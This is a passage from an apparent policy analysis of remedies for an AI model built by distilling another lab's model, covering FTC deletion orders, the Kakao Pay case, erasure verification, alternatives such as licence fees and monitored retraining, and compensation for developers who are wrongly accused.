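| Everalbum, 2021 | Faces in users' photos | Any model developed with them, even partly |
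| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data, without parents' consent | The data and any model developed with it, even partly |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images of customers' faces | The images and any algorithm developed with them |
| Alipay, 2025 | Data on 40 million Kakao Pay users | A model that scored whether customers could pay |

The Everalbum order shows how such a remedy works. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the faces, so a model would count even if the faces were a tiny share of its training data. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models. It also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and keep records of its compliance. FTC staff could interview willing employees and pose as customers. The settlement with WW and Kurbo, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's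 Personal Information* (2022), has the same 90-day deadline and also requires a sworn statement.

A sworn statement provides some assurance when the people who sign it live where American prosecutors can charge them for lying. Beta's managers live in State B, so State A could rely on their sworn statement only if State B would prosecute them for lying.

The Korean case is the closest to a dispute between countries. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, sent its users' data abroad without proper consent to Alipay's Singapore company, which built the scoring model for purchases in Apple's App Store. The Korean regulator ordered the model destroyed, which IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* calls the most striking part of the regulator's recent work. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties, Edaily reported. The company was considering an appeal, according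 to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. Alipay had a reason to obey because it handles payments for Korean customers, but a laboratory with no business in the country that gives the order has much less to lose by refusing.

The American practice of ordering deletion may be fading. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency never ordered it consistently. According to JOLT Digest, Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over privacy, and both kept the algorithms they had built.

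Shortly after Meador spoke, the AI company Clarifai deleted models without being accused of anything. The dating site OkCupid had given it nearly three million user photos in 2014. After the FTC settled with OkCupid, Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. By then twelve years had passed, enough time for several generations of models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether other models derived from the deleted ones survive.

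### What a proof of erasure shows

None of these orders included a technical check that the models were gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a matchbox. For one drive, inspectors could use a proof of secure erasure:

1. They disconnect the drive and its controlling computer from everything except their own machine.
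2. They send random data that fills the drive's whole capacity.
3. They choose a secret key and ask for a hash of everything on the drive, calculated with that key.
4. They calculate the same hash from their own copy of the random data and compare the two.

Random data cannot be compressed, so the drive has no room left for the weights. Because the key arrives last, the computer cannot work out the hash early and then throw the random data away.

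Inspectors who are short of time can ask for randomly chosen blocks instead of a hash of the whole drive. If Beta secretly kept 1 percent of the drive for part of a model, each requested block would have a 99 percent chance of missing that portion. The chance that 1,000 requests would all miss it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The method takes longer at a large site. Filling one terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes 13 minutes, but filling a data centre with 100 petabytes of storage would take about nine days even at a terabit per second. All of its other customers' data would also have to be moved elsewhere first.

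A drive may also hold more than its stated capacity. Solid-state drives have spare space, which the computer cannot normally access, to replace worn-out cells. If a 30-terabyte drive has 7 percent to spare, that is 2.1 terabytes, enough for two copies of a trillion-parameter model. Shredding the drives while inspectors watch is simpler and safer. Cloud providers, whose drives hold many customers' files, often prefer to encrypt each customer's data and destroy the key. But a key is typically 32 bytes long, so an engineer could copy it onto paper before it is destroyed.

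Done properly, these methods prove that particular devices no longer hold N, but they can't rule out copies on other devices. Syria's chemical weapons are a discouraging precedent. By January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared, more than a year before the chemical attacks that its investigators attributed to the Syrian air force.

### Looking for undeclared copies

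Suppose N had been closed-weight, so that Beta and its partners held the only copies. Inspectors would first inventory every drive that Beta and its cloud provider own and compare the serial numbers with purchase records. They would also check backups and access logs. An inventory is much more likely to turn up a forgotten copy than a hidden one, because someone who hides a drive will probably not record buying it.

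Employees may know about a hidden copy that other checks miss. Suppose each person who knows about one has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 30 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 79 percent. If only three know, it is 14 percent. Rewards and asylum could raise these chances, while loyalty or fear would lower them. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat refusing to cooperate as a breach in itself, so a state would gain little by keeping inspectors away from Beta's staff.

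The last check is to test Beta's later models. A hidden copy is worth little to Beta unless someone uses it, and if Beta built a new model from the copy's weights, a weight comparison would detect this even after a lot of retraining. State B could promise that Beta would submit every large model for this comparison for five years. The comparison would not detect Beta using the copy internally, and it would often miss a model that Beta had only distilled from the copy.

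If every copy of a closed-weight derivative is deleted, nobody can compare later models with it, so the technical body should keep one sealed copy, encrypted with a key that no single state holds. The FTC allowed Everalbum to keep material that the law required it to preserve, including evidence for pending lawsuits, if it described in detail what it was keeping and why.

### Weights that are already public

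N is open-weight, so no order to Beta or State B can recover the copies people have already downloaded. State B can make Beta remove its own copy, and State A can tell hosting sites on its territory to do the same. The sites could block the file by its hash, but changing a single number in the weights would change the hash, so they would have to run a lineage test on every upload. Even if they did, people could still share N directly.

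Under the 2001 articles, State B would owe compensation because restoring the earlier situation is impossible. An order to remove N may still be useful, since most businesses get models from a large hosting site or a cloud provider, and many would stop using N once those services dropped it. But the order's wording should not imply that it does more than this, and a government that announces it has "deleted" an open model is misleading its public.

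Models that others trained on N raise a harder question of fairness. The wording of the Everalbum order is broad enough to cover them all, but the order binds only the company and people acting with it. Gamma, the firm in a third country that distilled N, answers to its own government. Under the clause suggested earlier, Gamma would be liable only if it knew, or had good reason to know, where N came from.

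Whether to order deletion also depends on proportion. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 24 billion, or 0.16 percent, came from M through copies on the web. Deleting the whole model to remove their influence would usually be a burden out of all proportion to the benefit, unless those tokens gave the model a dangerous skill that it would otherwise lack.

### Alternatives to deletion

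**A licence fee** works even for public weights. Beta would pay Alpha, perhaps the $50 million from the damages example, and Alpha would give up its claim over N. But companies that know they can take first and pay the ordinary fee later have little reason to ask permission, so the fee should be higher for a company that used false accounts. A fee also doesn't help a state that controls M because it fears what the model can do.

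Limits on use address that fear better. State B could bar its army from using N and its cloud companies from selling access to it. People could still run N on their own machines, but serving millions of users takes a data centre, which a government can find.

If a derivative is closed-weight, the two states could agree to keep it in one monitored data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to stop a model's weights from leaving a site, and then monitoring the site closely. They also discuss limiting the data flow in and out of a group of chips so that the chips can answer questions but can't join a large training run. The same limit would slow theft of the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a model could still send out roughly 25,000 tokens every second, but a one-terabyte weight file would take almost four months to transfer.

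**Monitored retraining** lets Beta keep what it built honestly. Beta returns to the last checkpoint it saved before M's answers went in, and repeats the later training without them. Inspectors search the new training data for M's answers and test the finished model. If Beta used the answers only in the last stage, retraining takes little computing, since a thousand chips can repeat one pass of that size in about a day. The harder part is finding other data that is as good. If the answers were mixed in from the start, Beta would have to repeat all of the training, which takes about a month on 100,000 chips for a run of 10^26 operations. Beta could instead try "unlearning", which trains a model to forget particular material, but a little further training often brings the forgotten skills back.

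Retraining seems the best remedy for a closed-weight model whose developer kept good records. Retraining N would give Beta a clean successor, but the old version would stay in circulation, so State A would want a fee as well.

State A could offer to lift its sanctions in return for any of these. Just Security proposes reducing pressure on Chinese laboratories if they make verifiable commitments to end their distillation campaigns and dismantle the false accounts. This bargain is more realistic than demanding N back, and Alpha could partly verify compliance from its own logs.

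### If Beta was innocent

The weaker test in the earlier example gave a 64 percent probability of descent. A tribunal that ruled against every developer with that probability would be wrong 36 percent of the time. Orders made before the final decision should therefore be reversible. Beta could suspend downloads of N and hand over a sealed copy, but nobody should destroy N's weights or training data while the case is open.

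Under Article 50 of TRIPS, a court that issues an early order can require the applicant to deposit security and, if it later finds there was no infringement, to compensate the defendant. Article 48 provides compensation for defendants harmed by someone who abused enforcement procedures. A treaty on derivatives could copy both rules. If Beta earns $4 million a month from hosting N and the case is expected to last ten months, Alpha or State A would deposit $40 million before Beta had to take N down.

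National sanctions give an innocent company much less. Getting off the Entity List takes a unanimous vote and brings no compensation. If State A's sanctions also broke a treaty, State B could claim reparation for Beta's losses, and an investment treaty might let Beta claim directly. State A should also publish the correction as prominently as the accusation, because customers who read that N was stolen may never see the ruling that it was not. Upstage at least received an official apology within days.

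Money may not make up for the lost time, because a model that was competitive in March can be obsolete by December. Beta would also have the same difficulty as Alpha in proving lost profits. In 1990 an investment tribunal refused to award future profits to the foreign owner of a Sri Lankan shrimp farm destroyed during a military operation, because the business was too new to have a record of earnings. A treaty could spare young AI companies that argument by fixing in advance a payment for each day a model stays offline under a mistaken order.
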